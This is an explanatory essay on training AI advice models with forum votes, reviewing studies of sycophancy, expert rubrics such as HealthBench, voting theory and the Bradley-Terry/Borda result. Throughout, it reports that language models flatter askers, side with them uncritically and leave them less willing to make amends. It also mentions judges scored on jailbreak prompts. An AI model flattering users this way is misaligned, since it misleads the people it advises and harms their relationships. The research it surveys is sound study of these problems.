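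The team took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment didn't. Eight models found no fault with an average of 42 percent of the blamed posters, with a range of 18 to 65 percent. The team also collected 3,027 open-ended questions with human answers. Models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of their replies, compared with 22 percent for people, and accepted the asker's framing of the problem in 90 percent, compared with 60 percent.

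These figures don't all show bad advice. Some people need reassurance, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers to the open-ended questions as correct. The fault test does treat the top comment as correct, although its rank reflects timing and herding as well as judgment. ELEPHANT therefore measures how much more often models side with the asker than onlookers do, and the models may sometimes be right. The team also found that commonly used preference datasets reward sycophantic behaviour, which is more worrying for anyone who trains on preferences.

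A later version of the test depends less on whether the commenters were right. It presents each conflict twice, once from each side, and counts how often the model clears both narrators of blame. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on 1,000 conflicts with newer models from four companies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of conflicts through the interface for programmers and in 43 percent through the consumer app. Some of this may be general leniency, because a model that excuses everybody would also clear both sides.

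Across the four models and the various measures, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the programmers' interfaces, though DeepSeek's result was an exception. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which means that if half of a model's answers through the programmers' interface were sycophantic, about 88 percent of its answers in the app would be. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96 percent of sycophancy studies relied mainly on programmers' interfaces, so published figures may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users see. Developers should test an adviser in the app where people will use it.

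Flattery also changes what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. If people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would affirm about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

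In the two experiments in the team's 2025 preprint of the same title, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would have favoured the model that left people less willing to make amends. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain why people were less willing. Participants reported these intentions after one exchange, and the number who later apologised may differ.

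### Whether onlookers would correct the flattery

These results suggest that onlookers' votes could be a better training signal than the asker's approval. Readers of the woman's post have little reason to protect her self-image, and some have probably owed money to a relative. They might upvote a comment pointing out that she waited eighteen months without setting a repayment date, while she might well give it a thumbs-down.

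How much the votes would help depends on the forum. Am I the Asshole exists to assign blame, so its voters expect criticism. Advice forums are often kinder. Lu linked supportive language there to higher scores, as did Goyal and colleagues. A judge trained on those onlookers' votes could learn some of the same flattery.

*KARMA* offers a little direct evidence about sycophancy. The two Falcon models became less sycophantic after training. Their scores fell from about 0.48 to 0.37 on chat prompts and to 0.20 on Reddit conversations. LLaMA-8B became more sycophantic, and the Pythia models had scored close to zero from the start. Scott and Roberts found no statistically significant effect overall. The Falcon models also became less truthful, so training on votes may reduce flattery and still make a model less reliable.

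Onlookers reward comments that don't help the person asking. A joke mocking the brother entertains thousands of readers, and a confident "never lend to family" gives them something to agree on. They don't have to live with the results, because they won't be at the wedding. In a forum, such comments compete with more careful ones, and each person writes only a few, but a model trained on the votes could give everyone who asks the same popular mixture of jokes and widely shared opinions.

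The asker also knows things that onlookers don't. The woman knows whether she can afford to lose $3,000 and whether her brother ever answers his phone. If she rejects a plan as unworkable, her vote may be more informative than several hundred from strangers. It therefore makes sense to record the two signals separately, so that the developer can see when an answer pleases one group and annoys the other. Adding them together risks repeating what happened with GPT-4o.

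A developer can test for flattery by rewriting the loan question from the brother's side and asking the adviser to answer both versions. If it tells the sister to insist on repayment but tells the brother that family shouldn't chase family for money, it is pleasing whoever asks. An adviser trained on onlookers' votes might pass this test by giving both siblings the same advice, even if that advice only repeats what most of the forum already believed.

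## Is the advice that wins votes good advice?

An adviser that repeats what most of a forum believes may still give good advice, since large groups are often right about everyday problems. But advice can be good by at least four standards: readers like it, the person who asked is satisfied with it, experts approve of it, or things go well for the person who follows it. Votes measure the first, so a developer who trains on them assumes that popular advice usually does well by the other standards too.

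In the loan thread, the phone call won the vote. The woman might be happiest with the write-off, because it spares her an awkward conversation before the wedding. A debt counsellor would probably choose the repayment plan. Which reply would work out best depends on why her brother hasn't repaid the loan, which nobody in the thread knows. Suppose he lost his job in the spring and has told no one. He might agree to pay $150 a month, miss the second payment and stay away from the wedding out of embarrassment. The phone call would give him a chance to explain, and he could start paying $50 a month once he found work. If he still has his job and has just put off repaying her, the plan probably gets the money back, while the phone call gets her another vague promise.

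Most people ultimately care about how things turn out, but outcomes are the hardest standard to measure. Nobody sees what would have happened if the woman had done something else, and sensible advice sometimes fails through bad luck, so a researcher has to compare many people who received different advice. The researcher also has to decide whether to count the $3,000, the woman's peace of mind or the brother's, and how many months to wait before measuring the result. Asking people what they think of the advice is much easier.

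### How professionals rated top-voted comments

Kumar and colleagues ran two studies with 210 raters in all and found that raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to top-voted comments about self-discipline. In the first study, each of the 50 posts had four replies: the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of its thread and one reply from each model. Each of the 161 raters read two posts and all four replies to each, in random order. The team told raters only after they had finished rating that a model might have written some of the replies.

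Raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements. The statements covered whether the reply was clear, supportive, tailored to the person and likely to be effective, whether it aimed to please more than to guide, and whether the rater would go back to the same source. Raters then ranked the replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-term benefit.

The raters counted as experts because they worked in advice-giving jobs, and they didn't need a licence. They earned $3 for a task that took about 21 minutes, which left under three minutes to judge each reply and write a suggestion for improving it. A human-resources officer may know no more than the average forum member about how people build habits. The raters' approval is probably best seen as the opinion of more carefully chosen readers.

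The team presented the main study's average ratings as a chart but gave exact figures for three researchers' ratings of 20 newer posts:

| Statement (1 to 7) | 90th-percentile comment | Top-voted comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.07 | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 3.70 | 4.62 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 4.37 | 5.03 | 6.57 |
| Tailored to the person | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
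| Would seek advice again | 3.80 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| Pleases more than it guides | 3.28 | 3.45 | 5.03 |

The researchers also ranked the three replies to each post. GPT-4o's average rank is equivalent to winning 86 percent of its pairings, compared with 44 percent for the top-voted comment and 20 percent for the less popular one. The votes were somewhat informative, because the top comment beat the less popular one on every quality, as it did in the main study. But on every statement, GPT-4o led the top comment by more than the top comment led the less popular one.

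A high score on the last statement is a fault, and GPT-4o scored highest. Kumar and colleagues report the same pattern in the main study. The raters thought the model was more likely to try to please, but still expected its advice to work better. They may have been right, since a reply can be both flattering and useful. But the model's warmth may also have raised their other ratings, as friendly additions did in Lu's experiment.

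The rankings give little support to another conclusion from Kumar and colleagues, that GPT-4o gives better advice than GPT-5 and so gains on general benchmarks need not improve advice. The two models ranked about the same for overall effectiveness (p = 0.65). GPT-4o was ahead by about 0.14 standard deviations for long-run benefit, a small gap that chance could explain (p = 0.08).

The raters predicted that the models' advice would do even better in the long run, but the team didn't follow anyone who took the advice to test this. Still, a developer who pays for ratings can ask about long-run benefit at little extra cost, whereas forum voters judge by their own criteria.

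### Editing the popular comments

The models' lead could come from better advice or just from better writing. To find out, Kumar and colleagues ran a second study with 49 raters. They took the top human comment and GPT-4o's reply for 25 of the posts and had GPT-5 edit each in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 filled gaps it found itself, and in the second, it made only the changes that raters in the first study had asked for. The human comments with the first kind of edit ranked highest for overall effectiveness, while GPT-4o's replies with that edit ranked highest for long-run benefit.

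GPT-5 did much more than polish the comments. One post came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, and the top comment was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-5 kept the sentence and added a five-minute first step, ways to qualify cheaply, free practice sessions, a weekly check on progress and a crisis line. The raters were judging a forum member's idea with a lot of the model's advice attached, so the study cannot separate the effects of style and content, or establish that popular comments contain good ideas and need only polish.

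The edits based on raters' requests did no better than GPT-5's own edits, and the human comments edited this way came last in both rankings. But the team had told GPT-5 to add nothing that the raters hadn't asked for and to stay within 15 percent of the original length. Those limits alone could explain the result, so this isn't a fair test of expert input either.

### What highly voted finance comments added to a model

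People can lose money by following popular financial advice that is wrong. In *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities*, Kahl, Buz and colleagues (2024) collected posts and comments written between 2008 and 2022 on 15 finance-related subreddits. They paired comments that scored 3 or less with comments that scored at least 10 points more, without controlling for posting time. After filtering, their dataset, SocialFinanceQA, had 53,561 pairs, over 60 percent of them from the personalfinance subreddit.

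The team removed winning comments that a classifier flagged as offensive. The classifier flagged 36 percent of winning comments in wallstreetbets, a forum known for high-risk trading, and 3 percent in personalfinance.

They then trained several language models of about 7 billion parameters on the pairs. One was Zephyr, a chat model that was already fairly good at answering questions. Four raters scored answers on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them:

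| Quality | Low-scoring comment | Upvoted comment | Zephyr | Zephyr after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.06 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Specificity | 3.58 | 4.10 | 3.42 | 4.16 |
| Simplicity | 4.28 | 4.34 | 3.34 | 4.02 |
| Helpfulness | 3.82 | 4.32 | 4.66 | 4.30 |
| Objectivity | 3.42 | 3.72 | 4.72 | 4.18 |
| Total | 19.16 | 21.20 | 20.74 | 21.12 |

Training on the votes made Zephyr's answers more specific and simpler, but less relevant, helpful and objective. They also shrank from about 14 sentences to 8, closer to the 6 in an upvoted comment. The total score rose by only 0.38, which could be chance because each average covers about 50 answers. Upvoted comments were rated about two points higher than comments with low vote scores, a modest difference given the large gap in votes.

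Google's Gemini Pro also scored the answers, giving upvoted comments 16.77 and untuned Zephyr 21.42. Kahl and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias toward longer, model-written text. Their title's claim that models couldn't yet match the forums therefore rests largely on the human ratings, and the four raters were the researchers themselves.

The five qualities don't include financial accuracy. "Helpfulness" meant that an answer was friendly and polite, and "objectivity" meant that the writer's personal views didn't influence it. A reply that politely tells someone to put their emergency savings into one company's shares could score well on all five. Nobody checked how people fared after following the advice. Kahl and colleagues recommend that investors also consult books, scientific literature and trained professionals. Their results are mainly of historical interest now, since anyone can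 ask a current chatbot for a short, plain answer.

### Satisfied askers

In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, participants reported high satisfaction with the advice they got from language models, and the more satisfied they were, the more reliable and helpful they thought the model was. The study measured what participants thought of the advice, not whether it was sound or worked. The link between satisfaction and perceived reliability could also run either way, since people who like an answer may assume it's reliable, and models make their answers easy to like. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on flattery and apologies, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that AI advice, by default, doesn't tell people they are wrong.

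People may also want something different from the advice that raters score highly. In a survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates which chatbot they would choose for advice on their well-being. Only a minority chose a coach that gave structured, goal-focused guidance, the kind the models in the two studies were good at giving. More wanted a friend-like bot or an ordinary chatbot.

Askers' opinions of an adviser can also change with use, even when the adviser hasn't changed. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots knew things about the person from a survey or earlier conversations, while others started fresh each day. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on how long people had been using it than on whether it knew anything about them. A developer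 who compares satisfaction scores from new and regular users could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for better advice.

### What happened to people who followed AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial with a proper follow-up, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later to say whether they had followed any advice and to repeat a set of well-being questionnaires.

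Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The control group got tips about hobbies, and 59.5 percent said they had followed them. People didn't seem to be more careful when more was at stake. Although those with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, 62 percent of them still did.

It did not improve their well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on the study's combined score. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. In every group, depression or anxiety symptoms had worsened noticeably for roughly 6 to 8 percent of people.

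People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who didn't, but the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. They couldn't randomly assign people to follow the advice, so the trial can't show whether this explains the difference.

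This is not evidence that the advice was bad. The control group also had a friendly conversation with a chatbot and received tips, so the trial doesn't compare advice with no advice. A general well-being score can also miss specific benefits. If the woman got her $3,000 back, her answers about her mood three weeks later might hardly change. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered.

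The trial also shows why a developer shouldn't treat people following advice as proof that the advice is good. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model flattered them, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. A separate filter screened the chatbot's messages for harmful advice. Only 0.09 percent of messages were potentially harmful, and 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. This low rate is reassuring for everyday questions, but the researchers didn't test whether the model was accurate on technical ones.

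All the participants who discussed a problem talked to the same model, so the trial can't show whether people do better with popular advice than with expert advice.

### When experts can check the facts

In medicine, law and tax, part of a reply can be plainly wrong. The woman has a limited time to sue her brother, and in some US states the limit is shorter if she never put the loan in writing. A lawyer would ask at once whether the loan was in writing, but most voters wouldn't think of it, so a confident reply with the wrong deadline could easily get the most votes. Training on votes may make this worse, since Scott and Roberts's models became less truthful when trained on chat prompts.

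A developer can ask experts to write down what a good answer must contain instead of asking them which answer they prefer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, works this way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own scoring guide, and together the guides contain more than 48,000 criteria, according to the documentation in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of the context and whether the answer follows instructions.

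In an invented example, someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sore back. The guide gives 10 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, 5 for sending the person to a pharmacist or doctor, and 3 for asking about other medicines. It subtracts 8 for recommending a dose of ibuprofen. A reply with the warning and the question about other medicines gets 13 of 18 points, or 0.72. A warm reply that recommends a low dose gets −8, however many readers would have upvoted it. A grading model can apply the guide to any number of answers, so a developer could also use the total as the reward when training an adviser.

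### How far the physicians agreed

Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged each answer against a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's team had reported agreement between physicians of 55 to 75 percent, probably using a stricter measure.

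Much of the 77.5 percent agreement would be expected by chance. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree in about 65 percent of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians' agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, so removing the harshest graders would hardly help. Missing information mattered more. When the conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguity that a further question could have cleared up, the physicians split in 28.0 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent when the medicine was unsettled. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree when they know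 too little about the patient than when science hasn't resolved the question.

But this explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may come from inconsistent physicians, who might mark the same answer differently on another day. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often that happens.

Adviser models can also learn to satisfy a scoring guide without giving better care. By April 2025, OpenAI's models scored higher on HealthBench than answers written by physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The models may have given better answers, but a guide with about ten criteria also favours a long reply that covers everything, and a busy physician will probably leave some of it out. Averages can also hide dangerous failures. The 2025 survey of medical models reports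 that scores fell by a third when researchers measured worst-case instead of average performance.

### What experts and askers each know

Experts have often seen how similar cases ended. A debt counsellor may have watched a hundred repayment plans succeed or fail, while most voters know about one or two. Experts can also notice what every reply has left out, whereas voters can only choose among the replies that somebody wrote. Researchers in the UK and Hong Kong found such a gap in mental health advice, where people, social media posts and chatbots are all far more likely to suggest doing something extra than giving something up (University of Bath, *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list*, 2025). If every reply gives a tired person more to do, voters can't pick one that suggests doing less.

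The woman knows whether she can spare the money and whether she could bring herself to make the call. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most when they lacked this kind of information. In the UK trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. It also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up compared with a chatbot that lacked those details, but not compared with the control group. Askers also don't accept everything they hear. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

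Voters fall between the two. Some have professional knowledge and some have been through the same thing, but they know the asker's situation only from the post. When a question involves both facts and priorities, a developer could have experts write criteria for errors and omissions, such as a wrong legal deadline or a failure to ask whether the woman needs the money, and drop the replies that fail. Experts have no special authority on whether her brother's company at the wedding is worth $3,000, so votes could rank the remaining replies, and the asker could reject whatever she can't use.

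A trial could test whether this works better than votes alone. Researchers would randomly give people advice from one system or the other and ask them three months later whether the problem was resolved. If half of the people given vote-trained advice say yes, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent in the other group. The total of roughly 3,100 people is about a third more than Luettgau and colleagues recruited.

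## Whose judgment do the votes record?

The best argument for training a judge on votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two answers is better. One answer really is better, each voter picks it 60 percent of the time, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. The majority is right if at least 51 voters are:

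P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

If 101 voters are each only a little better than a coin toss, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out. The majority of three experts who are each right 80 percent of the time would be right only about 90 percent of the time. Threads in *AdvisorQA* drew an average of 164 votes, so 101 voters is a realistic crowd. On this argument, a developer should prefer a busy forum to a small panel.

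The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 percent of the time. This could easily happen with a question about a legal deadline that most people get wrong.

### When voters share a mistake

Voters in a thread aren't independent, because they all read the same post. The beach photos might lead nearly everybody to assume that the woman's brother has money. Suppose two-thirds of posts give a fair picture, and each voter judges those correctly 70 percent of the time. The other third contain a misleading detail, and each voter judges those correctly 40 percent of the time. The average voter is still right 60 percent of the time. But the majority of 101 voters is now right in only about 67 percent of threads, and the majority of ten thousand in very slightly fewer, because the majority gets nearly all the fair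 posts right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

Copying has a similar effect, and the herding experiments suggest that some voters copy. If 11 people think for themselves and eight others copy each of them, the 99 votes are only as reliable as 11 independent votes, and the majority is right 75 percent of the time.

Voters' different aims are a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that one answer is right for everybody. Suppose 60 voters care most about the $3,000 and 41 care most about the brother. The repayment plan wins, and nobody has made a mistake. Adding voters would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the woman herself cares more about the money or the brother.

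### Who is missing from the vote

People who don't use a forum can't vote on it. In August 2026, 25 percent of US adults said they used Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026). *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that the share was 26 percent a year earlier and 18 percent in 2021.

Reddit users differ from the population most clearly in age and education. In the 2025 survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 used Reddit, compared with 6 percent of those 65 and over, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. Gottfried and Park put the share at about 40 percent for people with a college degree and 15 percent for those with a high-school diploma or less. They also found that men were more likely than women to use Reddit, and Democrats more likely than Republicans. An older table, Pew Research Center's *Who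 uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, shows 23 percent of men and 12 percent of women using the site, when 18 percent of all adults did.

However, EMARKETER's *Reddit has outgrown its young stereotype* cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore in which people 35 and over made up 62 percent of Reddit's 124.5 million US visitors in March 2026. There are many more Americans over 35 than under 30, so older people can be a majority of visitors even if few of them use the site. Comscore's count is far higher than Pew's 25 percent would suggest, probably because it includes people who opened one thread from a search result. Many of those visitors won't have the account they need to vote.

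These figures cover only the United States. Reddit had more than 130 million daily users worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit's user base grows to more than 130 million daily actives* (Hutchinson, 2026). A judge trained on Reddit's votes therefore learns from people in many countries, in proportions that the developer can't see.

Using the site is also different from taking part in it. Pew Research Center's *Online Community and Connection in America* (2026) found that 15 percent of US adults belonged to a community on a discussion forum such as Reddit, Nextdoor or Discord. Among members of online communities of all kinds, 74 percent had ever posted or shared something in the one they visited most, which would include anyone who had done so only once.

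Reddit doesn't publish who cast which vote, so outsiders can't compare voters with readers. The closest evidence is Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (2026), a survey about news on all kinds of sites. It found that 45 percent of US adults had liked or saved a news post in the previous week, and 26 percent had publicly posted, shared or commented about news. If people behave similarly on advice forums, voters are a broader group than commenters, though many readers neither vote nor comment.

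According to the 2025 figures, an American under 30 is eight times as likely to use Reddit as one over 65. If younger users also voted twice as often as older ones, the average person under 30 would cast sixteen times as many votes as the average person over 65. Frequent voters also have more influence on vote scores, so ten people who vote in every thread count as much as a thousand who each vote in one thread out of a hundred.

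Some voters also leave. About a third of US adults have left an online community, according to Pew Research Center's *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* (2026). More than eight in ten of them cited lost interest, which is weak evidence of their views, but 57 percent cited too much arguing and 43 percent cited harassment. The people who stay may therefore be more comfortable with blunt replies than those who left. Among those who had left, 50 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats cited too much politics.

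Most leavers under 50 also said they no longer needed the community because their lives had changed. On an advice forum, this could remove the people with the most useful experience. Somebody who has paid off their debts has less reason to keep reading a debt forum, so its voters may include many people who are trying a plan and few who have finished one. The survey covered every kind of online community, and nobody has shown that this happens on advice forums. A forum's moderators could check by asking members how long they have been there and why they came.

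Moderators shape the record too. Suppose the woman posts on a forum that bans religious advice, and somebody suggests that she and her brother take the matter to their priest. If a moderator deletes the comment after ten minutes, it stops collecting votes, and a developer who copies the thread a month later won't find its text. A judge trained on that thread will have no evidence of whether readers liked such suggestions, but will still give them a score.

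### One site, many electorates

Even a perfect survey of Reddit's users wouldn't describe the voters in one subreddit. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance, using comments from 2019 to 2023. They trained a model to predict each community's net votes from a comment, its post's title and the time. They then had a language model rewrite comments to change only one quality, such as formality or sarcasm, and compared the predicted votes. In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" makes a comment slightly more formal and raises its predicted score from 2 to 5.

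Closely related communities had quite different tastes. AskScience, for example, preferred very supportive comments much more strongly than its joke offshoot, ShittyAskScience, did. Rewriting a comment keeps its content roughly constant, which ordinary comparisons of popular and unpopular comments can't do. But nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the results depend on the model's predictions for text that no member wrote.

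The people who vote in a forum can also change while its name stays the same. According to Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?*, Reddit is introducing a "For You" feed that mixes posts from a person's own communities with recommended ones. A thread about a family loan could then collect votes from people who never chose to join a forum about families or money. A developer who combines threads from before and after the change may be mixing votes from two different audiences.

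### What happens to the minority

If 80 percent of voters prefer answer A and 20 percent prefer answer B, a Bradley-Terry judge that fits their votes perfectly scores A 1.39 higher than B, since sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8. Always showing the higher-scoring answer means the minority never gets the one it wanted, although no other fixed choice would satisfy more people.

How unfair this is depends on whether the minority changes. If the 20 percent in the minority are different people on each question, everybody gets the answer they prefer about 80 percent of the time. If they are the same people every time, a fifth of the audience never gets the answer it prefers. The judge's accuracy is 80 percent in both cases, so the usual test doesn't distinguish them.

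Training an adviser makes the imbalance more extreme. Suppose an adviser starts out equally likely to write A or B. With β at 1, the ideal adviser under the penalised objective writes A 80 percent of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used, the odds become 4^10 to one, so it would write B about once in a million answers. Real training moves toward this ideal but stops short of it.

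Showing A and B in proportion to the vote would let some of the minority see the one they prefer. But the share of all people who see their preferred option would fall from 80 to 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because most of the people shown B would have preferred A. A better remedy needs information about who is asking, which pooled votes don't contain.

### The hidden Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled judge may not follow the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but that the judge doesn't receive, such as a voter's identity. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers.

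Suppose 60 percent of the voters on the woman's question rank the repayment plan first, the phone call second and the write-off last. The other 40 percent rank the phone call first, the write-off second and the plan last. The plan beats each of the other two answers by 60 to 40, so it averages 60 percent. The phone call gets 40 percent against the plan and 100 percent against the write-off, so it averages 70 percent. The write-off averages 20 percent. The judge ranks the phone call first, although 60 percent of voters would have chosen the plan.

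Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these three comparisons shows how this happens:

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first answer | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call over plan | 40% | 58% |
| Plan over write-off | 60% | 78% |
| Phone call over write-off | 100% | 82% |

If each answer gets a single score, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures in the middle column. Training instead produces scores that get each answer's average right. The phone call's two predictions, 58 and 82 percent, average 70 percent, as do its real results. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the answers by their real averages. In the first row, the judge therefore wrongly predicts which answer most people prefer.

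That may be fine for the woman. Every voter ranks the phone call first or second, while 40 percent rank the plan last, so the phone call is a reasonable compromise. But the judge's ranking depends on which other answers are in the data. If nobody had suggested writing the money off, an answer almost nobody wants, the plan would have beaten the phone call by 60 to 40, and the judge would have ranked the plan first.

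Supporters of the plan could also return it to first place by claiming that the phone call is the worst answer. The averages would then be 60 percent for the plan, 50 for the write-off and 40 for the phone call. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way. Most forum voters don't know that anyone will train a judge on their votes, so misreporting is a bigger worry when people know what their ratings are for.

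The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely, and a judge that can give each answer any score. In practice, forum comparisons are limited and uneven (the timestamp rule kept only one of the woman's three pairs, for example), and a real judge has to use the same network for every thread. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the kind of error pooling causes than to what a particular judge will do.

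### Counting heads, not stakes

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

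Suppose 80 percent of students have high incomes and lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20 percent gain 10 each. Mentioning the grants raises the average by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1) but loses the comparison 80 to 20. More feedback would only increase the judge's confidence in the wrong answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry training does rank answers correctly when hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way. That might be roughly true of two wordings of one repayment plan, but is unlikely to be true of a plan and a write-off. They also caution that giving more weight to strong preferences, the obvious correction, could favor the people with the most extreme ones.

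Their experiment on real data shows a similar compromise. In the dataset, from Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the judge's input didn't show which. They tested the judges on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The judge trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4 percent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both 25.1 percent. Pooling the labels also cut accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons from 72.6 to 68.2 percent. The hidden factor here was the question raters answered rather than who they were, but a judge can't distinguish the two.

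The team also trained judges that return a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, differences between the texts explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that voters are applying different standards, even without knowing who they are.

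### Whose views reward models reflect

A developer might expect a judge to reflect the people who supplied its data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions reward models match. Elle had seven open models, all from 2023, score the possible answers to 493 opinion questions from Pew surveys. A softmax turned each model's scores into shares that add up to one, and Elle compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

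Suppose that, in a survey on whether people should lend money to relatives, 20 percent of a group answer "always", 50 percent "sometimes" and 30 percent "never". A judge's scores give 50, 30 and 20 percent for the same answers. Moving the judge's shares to match the group's takes an average of 0.4 steps along the scale, out of a possible 2. The match is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.8. Elle averages this figure over all the questions.

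How closely a model matched people's judgments depended more on the model than on the group. On a second dataset, which uses people's conversations with language models and a different measure of distance, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across seven models. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, and it was higher within categories such as income (0.91) and political party (0.83) than within education (0.42). The best matches were with people from the American South with less formal education. People with extreme political views and members of certain religious groups matched less well.

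This result is almost the opposite of what Reddit's user figures suggest. It doesn't contradict those figures, because these were general-purpose judges rather than judges of one forum's advice. But a developer shouldn't guess a judge's leanings from a list of its data sources.

The measure may also explain part of the result. If a judge gives every option nearly the same score, the softmax spreads its shares almost evenly. That will look like a fair match for any group whose members disagree with each other, and a poor match for a group whose members mostly choose one end of the scale, as people with extreme political views may do. Elle could test this by adding a fake judge that scores every option equally and checking whether the groups still rank in the same order.

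Training on a judge also amplifies a small lean, as the example with β showed. An adviser trained to maximise the scores in the lending question would say "always" far more than half the time. So which option scores highest may matter more than how closely the shares match. Elle also found that telling the judges which group to represent wasn't enough to overcome their biases. Those models are now three years old, and newer judges may respond better to such instructions.

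### The dispute over Delphi

Researchers have already argued publicly about pooled judgment in the case of a model trained on moral opinions. In *Delphi* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and US crowdworkers supplied most of the judgments. The model returned a verdict on a short description of a situation, and anyone could request one through a public website. For example, its verdict was that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Human evaluators agreed with up to 92.1 percent of the model's verdicts.

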